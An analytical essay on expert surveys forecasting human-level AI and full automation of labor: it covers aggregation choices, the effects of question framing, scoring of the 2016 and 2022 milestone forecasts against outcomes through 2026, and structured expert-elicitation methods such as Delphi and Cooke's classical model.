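Suppose three people give chances of 2%, 10% and 90% that HLMI will arrive by 2050. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. For 2100 they say 20%, 95% and 100%, so the mean is 72% and the median is 95%. The median curve starts lower and finishes higher than the mean curve, so it makes the group look more confident. Adamczewski found this pattern for both measures of general capability and for all four occupations in the survey.

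The choice matters most when opinion is split. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, he found one big group with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%, so the average falls in the middle, where few respondents are. A minority can also hold the mean down for centuries. If a fifth of respondents think full automation will practically never happen, the mean can't rise much above 80%, however sure everyone else is.

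Some forecasting researchers recommend a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person answers 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric method's result falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric method fails on the ESPAI data because many respondents answer 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the pooled figure zero. When Adamczewski limited every answer to between 10% and 90%, the method gave roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. In effect, the published curves ignore how far answers fall below 10% or rise above 90%.

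He chose the median, though he had little confidence that it was better. More boldly, he then treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers, giving each wording equal weight. The table compares the results.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
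| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His calculation puts the FAOL date at 2110, a few years earlier than the published 2116. His pooled date of 2073 is 26 years later than the usual headline figure of 2047, and nearly all of the difference comes from including the FAOL answers. When he applied his new curves and average to HLMI alone, the 50% year stayed close to 2047. His methods therefore did not overturn the old result, and it is a mistake to quote 2073 as the correction of a statistical error.

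Adamczewski argues for pooling on the grounds that readers will remember only one number and will otherwise pick the one they like. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave the HLMI date, and only one of those also gave the later FAOL date. The other 13 gave neither.

Pooling the answers gives 2073, a date that neither wording produced on its own. It is a fair summary of divided opinion if the two wordings describe the same event, but if they describe different events, it is not a forecast of either. Publishing both dates side by side seems safer, as long as people quote both.

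A single forecast year doesn't show how much researchers disagree. On the pooled measure, the middle half of respondents put the probability of full automation anywhere from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. The shaded band around the curve in the original charts is much narrower because it shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. The band narrowed in 2023 because more people responded, even though they agreed no more than before.

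The respondents may not realise how much their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from a typical researcher's. Only 10% chose "a lot", and 44% chose "not much".

### Years or probabilities

The first randomised experiment concerns the form of the question. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities and had to say in how many years the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got fixed years and had to give the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. The organisers kept each person on the same form throughout the survey. These are the median answers from 2023, including those of the separate respondents who got the FAOL question:

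| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

To be consistent, someone who answers "20 years" when asked when the chance of HLMI will reach 50% must answer "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. Yet respondents asked for the date gave a median of 20 years, while those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%. Similarly, in 2016 the median date for a 50% chance was 40 years away, but the median chance within 40 years was 30%.

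Each respondent answered only one of the two forms, assigned at random, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two groups should hold much the same beliefs. At least half of the first group put the 50% year no more than 20 years away, which is equivalent to giving the next 20 years a chance of 50% or more. About half of the second group should then also have given 50% or more, but fewer did. With about 850 people in each group, chance differences between the groups are not a good explanation.

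After curve fitting and averaging, the fixed-probabilities answers put HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the fixed-years answers put it 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 comes from weighting the two forms equally. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form is more accurate.

The effect also appears in forecasts of when machines could do a concrete, familiar job, that of a retail salesperson. Among respondents given fixed years, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. Adamczewski shows that about 85% of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier. A clearer definition of HLMI therefore probably wouldn't close the gap.

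Nobody has established the cause, but the two forms encourage different ways of answering. Asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% seems to assume that there is one. Respondents could write "never", but the averages Adamczewski reports imply that fewer than one in a hundred did so for the 50% year of either HLMI or FAOL. On the other form, a sceptic can enter zero, and at least 15% of respondents gave FAOL no chance within 50 years. People who see 10, 20 and 40 years on the form may also take these as the range that experts consider reasonable, and spread their probabilities over them.

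Wording can distort answers much more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the size of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of some familiar rare events gave far lower figures. AI researchers may be somewhat less susceptible because they work with numbers, but a factor of two in the date is still a large effect for such a small change in the question's form.

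### Tasks or occupations

The other experiment asked some respondents about HLMI and others about FAOL, and it produced the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116. The gap has exceeded 50 years in all four rounds, so it isn't specific to one sample. The form of the question doesn't explain it either, because the table above shows that respondents expected FAOL much later than HLMI whether they gave years or probabilities. The median chance within the next 20 years was 30% for HLMI, which covers every task, and 2% for FAOL, which covers every occupation.

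The logic here is slightly different from that of the first experiment. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an occupation consists of tasks, then machines can do every occupation too. Whenever one event guarantees another, the second must be at least as likely as the first:

P(all occupations by year t) ≥ P(all tasks by year t)

So a forecaster who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 has to give FAOL at least a 50% chance by then, and possibly more, since some tasks may belong to no occupation. But the pooled FAOL forecast doesn't reach 20% until about 2051.

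The FAOL question didn't assume that science continues undisrupted, so perhaps its respondents were allowing for war or economic collapse. This could explain some of the gap, but respondents would have to be extremely pessimistic for it to explain all of it. To go from a 50% chance without a disruption to an overall chance below 20%, they would have to think that a major disruption before 2047 was more than 60% likely and that it would rule out full automation by then.

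A second defence is that people read the words differently. Grace and colleagues suggest from their tests of the questions that some may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Others may have taken FAOL to mean that employers actually replace everyone, despite the instruction to think of "feasibility, not adoption". The blogger thezvi similarly suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job. Such misreadings are quite plausible. Sarma and colleagues made the adoption mistake in a long review with the survey in front of them, so a researcher hurrying through it for $50 could easily have done the same. But this defence makes the respondents' answers logical only if they were answering a different question from the one the survey asked.

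The order of the questions may also matter. The FAOL respondents had just considered four particular jobs and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Their most common choices were in computing and mathematics, where many of them work, followed by the sciences and healthcare. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate is likely to give a late date for automating all jobs. The HLMI respondents had no such prompt and may have had ordinary tasks in mind.

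If that is the main cause, the FAOL answers deserve more attention than they get. Strictly speaking, AI reaches general capability only when it can do every task, and only the FAOL group had to think about which would come last. The HLMI date would then be closer to a forecast of when AI can do most tasks. Vivid examples can also mislead people, though, and a researcher may give too late a date just because they can't imagine a machine doing mathematical research.

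The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the definition, the assumption about disruption and the preceding questions all changed together. Random assignment shows only that the two versions, taken as a whole, produce different dates. To find out which difference is responsible, AI Impacts would have to ask some people the HLMI question after the questions about jobs, and ask others the FAOL question without them.

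### What inconsistency says about calibration

Calibration is measured over many events, so one pair of inconsistent dates for HLMI doesn't show that the researchers are badly calibrated or that either date is wrong. Two forecasters can give different chances for the same event and both be well calibrated over the long run. Suppose 30% of a set of events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is well calibrated, and so is one who gives half of them a 60% chance and the rest 0%, if 60% of the first half happen and none of the others do.

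The evidence is stronger when the same bias runs through many questions, as it does with fixed years and fixed probabilities. Suppose a survey covered 100 milestones, and for a certain year one question form produced an average chance of 50% and the other an average of 30%. The average of well-calibrated forecasts must match the share of events that happen, so at most one form can be well calibrated, the first if 50 milestones arrive by that year or the second if 30 do. If 40 arrive, both forms are biased, but the average of the two matches the share that arrived, which is an argument for combining them, as AI Impacts does.

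The inconsistency limits how precisely anyone should read the headline date. Changing the form of the question moves the HLMI date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it by 69, so the survey isn't precise enough for a planner to treat 2042 and 2047 as meaningfully different. The inconsistency doesn't show which form gives the more accurate date, or whether the truth lies between them, but forecasts of single milestones whose dates have passed can help with that. Comparisons between rounds are more reliable, because the organisers kept the wording almost identical. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was nearer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

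Agreement between the two question forms would have been little evidence that the forecasts were accurate, since researchers can be consistently wrong. But AI Impacts found the disagreement only because it asked in more than one way. If it had asked everyone for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, its 2023 survey would have reported a date of about 2040, and nothing in the data would have suggested that the same people would have said 2057 if asked differently.

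## Scoring the surveys' milestone forecasts

Nobody can score the surveys' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) yet, but respondents also forecast when AI would manage single tasks, and many of those dates have passed. The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks, from winning at poker to folding laundry. Levermore (2023) compared the forecasts with what AI had done by February 2023 and concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job". The arithmetic supports the weaker conclusion that their dates were about right on average, but they had little idea which tasks would come first.

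### Turning dates into a score

The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe what a lab could have done, so Levermore checked whether anyone had publicly done each task. To allow a year for the work, he compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what had been done by six and a half years after it. This method counts tasks that labs could do but never attempted as not done, so it makes AI progress look slower than it would under the survey's definition.

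He used only the answers of people who had named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other respondents had given chances for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and none of those dates had arrived. For each task he took the median answers and rounded the chance down to the nearest of the three levels. For example, the median respondents gave AI a 10% chance of writing a good school history essay within two years and a 50% chance within seven. After five and a half years he counted this as 10%, although the chance implied by their answers was probably nearer 40%. For four tasks the chance was still below 10%, and he rounded it up to 10%.

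| Chance after rounding | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The Brier score follows from the table:

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

Levermore judged that AI had done ten of the tasks. The experts' rounded probabilities imply that they expected only 6.8, but rounding down made them look more pessimistic than they were. Reading the original answers by eye, Levermore estimated that they had expected about nine. That agrees well with his count of ten, though he was unsure of the count and gave it a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

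He then tested whether a more cautious or a more excited group would have done better. Multiplying every wait by 1.5 would have given a score of 0.26 according to the post's summary, or 0.27 according to its list of results. Dividing every wait by 1.5 would have given 0.29. With a factor of 1.2, the score would have been 0.25 for longer waits and 0.24 for shorter ones. The experts' actual forecasts scored better than all four of these altered versions.

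These gaps are probably too large. Applying the stated rounding rule to the published table gives 0.24 for the longer waits and 0.25 for the shorter ones. The 0.27 seems to come from counting any chance below 10% as zero, which penalizes late forecasts more heavily. The real dates still score best, but by only 0.03 or 0.04.

The scored answers all came from people who were asked for years rather than probabilities, the form of the question that gives earlier dates. Moving their dates later made the score worse, which is modest evidence that this form did reasonably well on these tasks. But the difference between the two forms is less regular for single tasks than for HLMI. In a sample of ten tasks, Levermore found that asking for probabilities led to later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

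### Which tasks would come first

A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% every time. But suppose a forecaster had given all 32 tasks the same chance of 10 in 32, or 31%. The score would have been

0.3125 × 0.6875 = 0.215

which is almost the same as the experts' 0.2125. This forecaster would have known nothing about the difference between poker and laundry.

The comparison is a little unfair because nobody in 2016 could know that 31% of the tasks would be done by early 2023. A fairer comparison gives every task the experts' average probability, which was 21% after rounding. That baseline scores 0.225, so the experts' distinctions between tasks improved their score by about 0.012.

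This advantage is small. The score is made up of the variance of the outcomes, which was 0.215, plus 0.018 for the experts' poor calibration, minus 0.021 for their discrimination. Sorting the tasks perfectly would have improved the score by 0.215, so the experts achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement. Nearly three quarters of the improvement from discrimination came from poker, the only task they gave a 90% chance. On the other 31 tasks, the experts scored 0.219, worse than the constant forecast's 0.206.

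Levermore tested discrimination differently and got a result more favorable to the experts. He shuffled the forecasts so that each task received the dates meant for another, and the score rose to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas of AI would move fastest. But he shuffled only once. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and only about one in six scores 0.31 or worse. About one in nine does at least as well as the experts' real forecasts.

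So the experts probably knew something about the order, but luck could easily explain the result. Shuffled forecasts are also easier to beat than a constant forecast, because randomly reassigning the 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities worsens the score, and a constant forecast avoids this by giving every milestone the same probability.

### Disputed verdicts

Whether the experts beat the constant forecast can depend on a single verdict about whether a milestone was met. Soon after publishing, Levermore changed two of his verdicts. He had counted the video game StarCraft as won because DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human players, but decided that this wasn't enough for a milestone about beating the best. He had counted explaining a machine's moves in a game as not done, but changed his mind after ChatGPT explained its Scrabble moves to him. The two changes moved the score from 0.19 to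 0.21.

All of that change came from the explanations. The forecast for StarCraft was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not AI has done the task. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the task hasn't been done and 0.81 if it has, so changing the verdict on one such task moves the average over 32 tasks by 0.025.

| Change to the published verdicts | Tasks done | Experts | Constant forecast at the realised rate |
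|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.213 | 0.215 |
| StarCraft done | 11 | 0.213 | 0.226 |
| Explaining game play not done | 9 | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| School essay done | 11 | 0.238 | 0.226 |
| School essay and all Atari games done | 12 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

The hardest milestone to score is a school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. ChatGPT had been out for three months, and teachers disagreed about how good its essays were. Levermore judged that the milestone had not been met, but the blogger Alexander, who graded the same list later in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged that it had. If Alexander is right, the experts did worse than the constant forecast. Across the full range of 7 to 15 completed tasks, the score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34.

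Some milestones are worded in a way that makes it impossible to say firmly whether they have been met. For example, one in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) requires an explanation of a game move that "feels concise and complete to a layman". A chatbot could pass by inventing a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the move.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) used a stricter rule in *Forecasting AI Progress* and found fewer successes. They counted a milestone only when someone had achieved it and made it public. They calculated that the 2016 respondents had expected 3.92 of the tracked milestones to happen by January 2022, and two had. New respondents in 2019 had expected 1.65, and one had happened. With so few events, chance could explain either gap.

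One of their two successes was Atari, though Levermore, scoring a year later, marked it as not done. They credited Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat the human benchmark in March 2020. Researchers surveyed five or six months before that announcement had given the milestone a 50% chance of happening by 2024. Overall, the respondents expected slightly too many successes, but they still missed one that was months away.

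### The ten-year mark

According to the median answers, 28 of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance of being achieved by mid-2026, ten years after the survey. The table sorts the tasks by area and uses Alexander's verdicts from 2023, which seem to be the latest grading of the whole list. The numbers in brackets are the median predicted waits in years.

| Area | Done by 2023 | Not done in 2023 |
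|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge | Simple factual questions (5), open-ended factual questions (10), questions with no definite answer (10), school essay (7), transcribing speech (10) | Phone banking (6), translating like a fluent amateur (7), learning a language from subtitled films (10), reading aloud like a voice actor (10) |
| Code and science | Sorting long lists (5), simple Python programs (10) | Working out the physics of a virtual world (10) |
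| Vision | Grouping unfamiliar objects (4.5), rebuilding a scene from a new angle (10) | Recognising an object seen once (8) |
| Games | Poker (3), explaining moves (10) | Angry Birds (4), StarCraft (5), half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play (5), Go with a human amount of practice (8.5), all Atari games (10), an unfamiliar game (10) |
| Music | None | A top-40 song (10), a convincing Taylor Swift song (10) |
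| Robotics | None | Folding laundry (5.5), a 5 km race (10), assembling any LEGO set (10) |

That makes 11 of the 28 milestones met, or 12 with Agent57. Some of the others have surely been met since. Current models can very likely translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation. But confirming a milestone requires a result that meets the survey's description, and many of the descriptions include awkward conditions. For example, a shirt-folding robot must be as fast as a typical clothing-store employee.

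In Angry Birds, players knock down towers with a catapult. Experts gave AI an even chance of winning at it by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2022. It was the only task whose 90% year had passed without success when Alexander graded the list. It may also be the least informative failure, because few labs have any reason to care about the game. The survey's definition requires only that a well-funded lab could have won within a year, and one quite possibly could have. Labs have more reason to work on laundry, which experts had expected by the end of 2021, because a robot that could do it would be worth a great deal of money.

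Alexander counted in 2023 that six tasks had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and he called the accuracy "mind-boggling". But the timing of his count favoured early arrivals, because fifteen tasks had a median of exactly ten years and couldn't yet be late in 2023. Each of those still undone in mid-2026 now counts as late.

His favourite success also depends on which answers one uses. He praised the experts for predicting the school essay for 2023, which he graded as the right year. That date is the median answer from only those experts who were asked to name a year. Grace and colleagues combined both forms of the question, which gave a wait of 9.6 years, and published a date of 2026. A three-year error is still good for a forecast made before ChatGPT, but less impressive than an exact match.

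### Mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics. Respondents in 2016 gave AI a 10% chance by 2031, and even odds by 2051, of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for university students. They gave it even odds by 2066 of proving theorems worthy of the top journals.

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for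 88 hours. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

These results make it safe to count the Putnam milestone as feasible. The contest's problems have known solutions, and students solve them in a morning or an afternoon. A lab whose model can answer a question that mathematicians failed to answer for generations could surely prepare a model for the Putnam within a year. The forecast was therefore at least 25 years too late.

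The theorem milestone is harder to judge. It required AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems itself. AI has produced hundreds of solutions in a few months, which is enough to count as routine, but people had posed the famous problems. The New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach to Navier–Stokes that he had developed with Levent Alpoge of Anthropic, though OpenAI denied having any access to their work. A strict judge might not count the milestone as met until AI chooses the theorems itself, but even for that, the forecast of 2066 now looks far too late.

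Later respondents had much more information and still missed the date. According to Todd, the median date in the December 2024 survey for AI solving a Millennium-type problem was about 2054. AI solved one 21 months after the survey, roughly 28 years early. The same survey's date for HLMI was 2042, 12 years before its date for the Millennium-type problem. In the 2023 survey, the two dates were only three years apart.

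Specialists in AI forecasting also did badly. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and says he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That worry was reasonable, because contest problems are chosen to be solvable. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

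Under Levermore's rounding rule, the 2016 survey gave nine tasks a 90% chance of being achieved by mid-2026, 19 tasks a 50% chance and four tasks a 10% chance. The 19 tasks at 50% have the same effect on the survey's ten-year score whether or not they are achieved. The two mathematics tasks, now settled, worsen the score considerably because AI achieved them despite the 10% forecast. Of the nine tasks at 90%, AI had done four by 2023: poker, sorting, grouping objects and simple factual questions. The other five were phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, quick Atari learning and laundry.

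If AI has managed none of those five, the experts score 0.33, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% throughout. If it has managed all five, they score 0.20. They need at least four to do better than 0.25. The rule allows a year for feasible tasks to appear in public, so the final count isn't due until mid-2027. Not counting the theorem milestone would improve the experts' score by 0.025 in each case.

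### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts repeated the 32 questions in the summer of 2022, and the new answers were far less accurate. Alexander found that nine tasks happened earlier than the median forecast, and none happened on time or late. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of success so soon.

AI had already done some of these tasks before the 2022 survey. The AI Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents forecast a win for 2027. They gave 2025 for grouping unfamiliar objects and for writing simple Python programs, both of which Alexander dates to 2021. AI Impacts had kept the old questions, even for tasks AI had already done, so that the rounds would be comparable.

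Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't include something that had already happened, and so read the milestone as harder than it was. Alexander checked this by looking at five milestones that, by his account, ChatGPT was the first system to meet. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, so respondents in the summer of 2022 couldn't have been confused by an existing success. Their median forecasts for the five were waits of four, five, five, nine and ten years.

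The count of nine early milestones may be too low. Alexander's table for the 2016 forecasts lists speech transcription and rebuilding a scene from video as done, but his table for the 2022 forecasts lists them as not done. The 2022 respondents expected both in 2027, so counting them as done would bring the total to 11 early and none late.

He suspects that respondents often choose a wait that sounds reasonable, such as five years for a moderately hard problem, and would choose the same wait in any year. If they always did this, every date would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and keeping the old dates. This habit would make the same group look accurate in one survey and inaccurate in the next, depending on when a breakthrough arrived.

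Habit doesn't explain everything, though. In 2022 the forecast date was 2027 for the Putnam, 24 years earlier than in 2016, and 2037 for top theorems, 29 years earlier. The 2022 respondents had evidently noticed progress in mathematics, since their forecasts there were far better than their predecessors', though worse on nearly everything else. Two years later, the forecast of 2054 for a Millennium-type problem suggests that they, or at least their colleagues, didn't expect progress on contests to carry over to research.

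These forecasts also changed less after ChatGPT's release than one might expect. Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. Researchers in the later surveys still gave later dates than those surveyed in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that could be compared.

### When every task counts

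Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a prediction of how many tasks AI will have done, but not in a prediction of when HLMI will arrive, because that depends on when AI can do the last task.

Suppose a panel forecasts that AI will master each of 20 tasks in 2030, but AI masters ten in 2025 and ten in 2035. The average error is zero, so the panel looks unbiased, even though its date for the full set is five years too early. If AI instead masters 19 tasks in 2025 and the last in 2035, the panel's forecasts are 4.5 years too late on average, but its date for the full set is still five years too early.

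An early success on one task brings HLMI closer only if that task would otherwise have come last. This may well have happened in mathematics. The 2016 respondents put theorem-proving in 2066, later than any other task on the list, so anyone who believed them had a good reason to expect a late date for HLMI. That reason has gone, but it is less clear what replaces it, because experts have been pushing back their dates for the remaining tasks. In 2022 they moved laundry to 2027, more than five years later than before.

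A forecaster of HLMI therefore needs to know which tasks will be hardest, and forecasters' record is weakest on this question. The 2016 group showed very little ability to tell which milestones would come sooner. For the 2022 group, Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order of milestones at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

The rule for counting successes also matters most for the last milestones on the list. If a milestone counts only once it has been achieved publicly, one that nobody finds worth attempting, like Angry Birds, can delay reaching the threshold for years. HLMI requires only that machines could do each task, so neglect doesn't delay it, but someone then has to judge whether labs could do the tasks they haven't tried.

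The mathematics result is much stronger evidence of broad ability than Deep Blue's chess was, because language models also write, program and answer questions, but it may not mean that the whole threshold is close. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to take the risk of an AI takeover seriously once AI solved Millennium problems. He thinks people should now take that risk seriously, and he has a point that they shouldn't replace the test with a new one.

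But mathematicians do more than prove theorems. The Straits Times reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote in September 2026 that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A machine could meet both mathematics milestones and still leave much of a professor's job undone. Meeting them would also be very little evidence that machines can do physical tasks such as laundry.

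The surveyed researchers don't seem to base their forecasts of general capability on their milestone forecasts. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when respondents expected the milestones and when they expected human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Between 2022 and 2023, the average milestone forecast moved one year earlier, while the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier. Even if the experts had forecast the milestones well, that would only weakly support their HLMI date.

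## Formal methods of expert elicitation

The researcher surveys count every respondent equally, regardless of how well they have forecast before. Analysts who need numbers for things they can't measure, such as the chance of a reactor accident or how fast an ice sheet will melt, often use structured elicitation instead. They follow a set procedure to get probabilities from a small panel of experts, check those probabilities and combine them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, write that structured elicitation should be "sharply distinguished" from expert surveys. They discourage mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough of them reply.

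### Delphi and IDEA

Delphi, the oldest of these procedures, comes from RAND. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) applied it there to forecasts decades ahead. A coordinator puts the same questions to experts who don't know who gave which answer. After the first round, everyone sees a summary, usually the median and the range that holds the middle half of the answers. Experts with unusual answers give their reasons, and everyone can revise. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to change one's mind without embarrassment.

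The answers usually converge, but the final numbers don't show whether the experts have learned anything. Suppose five experts first date AGI to 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2100, and after two rounds of feedback they say 2040, 2042, 2045, 2050 and 2060. The median is still 2045, but the range has shrunk from 70 years to 20. If the outliers changed their minds because of a good argument, the narrower range deserves more trust. If they just didn't want to stand out, the panel knows no more than before but looks more certain.

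Discussion doesn't always bring forecasts closer together. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the discussions in a 2022 tournament on existential risks (XPT), while the spread of the domain experts' dates grew by 35%.

In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", each expert first investigates the question alone and writes down a private estimate, including a low and a high value. The experts then see each other's estimates without names and discuss why they differ, while a facilitator asks for evidence and counterexamples. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these with a formula instead of seeking agreement.

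The discussion helps catch misreadings. If some of the surveyed researchers took "full automation of labor" to mean that employers actually replace every worker, a few minutes of discussion would probably have revealed it. Keeping the final estimates separate preserves real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues argue that structured disagreement is more valuable than consensus, because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values.

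But a well-run discussion among overconfident people may still produce an overconfident forecast. Neither anonymity nor debate shows which panel members are good at quantifying their uncertainty.

### Cooke's test

The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" adds a test of the experts. Before estimating the quantity of interest, they answer seed questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. In one elicitation for the US Centers for Disease Control, analysts asked 48 experts how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016 contained salmonella (the answer was 200).

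For each seed question an expert gives three numbers: a 5% point, which the true value has only a 5% chance of falling below, a 50% point and a 95% point. These divide the possible answers into four bins. A well-calibrated expert's true values should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst measures the mismatch with the statistic

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in bin k, and pₖ is the share expected if the expert is perfectly calibrated. The sum, called the relative entropy, is zero when the two sets of shares match exactly. The table shows the calculation for an expert who answered ten questions.

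| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Actual count | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 5% | 3 | 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.05) = 0.538 |
| Between the 5% and 50% points | 45% | 3 | 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.45) = −0.122 |
| Between the 50% and 95% points | 45% | 2 | 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.45) = −0.162 |
| Above the 95% point | 5% | 2 | 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.05) = 0.277 |
| Total | 100% | 10 | 0.531 |

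This gives T = 2 × 10 × 0.531 = 10.6. The analyst compares T with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because any three of the shares determine the fourth. The p-value is about 0.014, meaning that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance only about 1.4% of the time. Cooke uses this p-value as the calibration score.

The expert's middle estimates showed no clear bias, since six true values fell below them and four above. But the ranges were too narrow. The expert was supposedly 90% sure of each one, so about one of the ten true values should have fallen outside its range, but five did.

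If the counts had been 1, 4, 4 and 1, the score would have been about 0.83, roughly 60 times higher. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without the information score, experts could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. With ten questions, an expert whose ranges are so wide that the true values all fall in the two middle bins, five in each, still gets 0.55 for calibration. But information scores vary much less than calibration scores, so narrow ranges can't make up for the poor calibration of the expert in the table. The analyst also sets a minimum calibration score, and experts who score below it get zero weight.

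A ten-question test can expose gross overconfidence, but it can't rank two fairly good experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three critics of the Classical Method. Robert Clemen thinks it probably needs more than ten questions, and Bolger and Rowe calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

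### Whether the weights help

The first large comparison covered 45 studies and favoured performance weights over equal weights. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the analysts scored both on the same seed questions that had set the weights. This gave performance weights an unfair advantage. When Clemen left out one question at a time and predicted it from the others, performance weights did better in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

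Later studies had more data and a better design. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) weighted experts by their performance on 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 when a study has ten seed questions. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

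The performance-weighted forecasts did better overall because their narrower ranges made them considerably more informative. On the questions left out, their overall score was typically 1.6 times that of the equally weighted forecasts. Their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.

In the same data, about three quarters of the 530 experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level, where only about one in 20 well-calibrated experts should fail. The 530 were answering questions about their own fields, including volcanoes and food poisoning.

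Cooke and colleagues tested whether these differences reflect only tiredness or luck, which would make weighting experts by them pointless. They shuffled answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mixture of the panel's answers. If only luck separated the real experts, a panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck may explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

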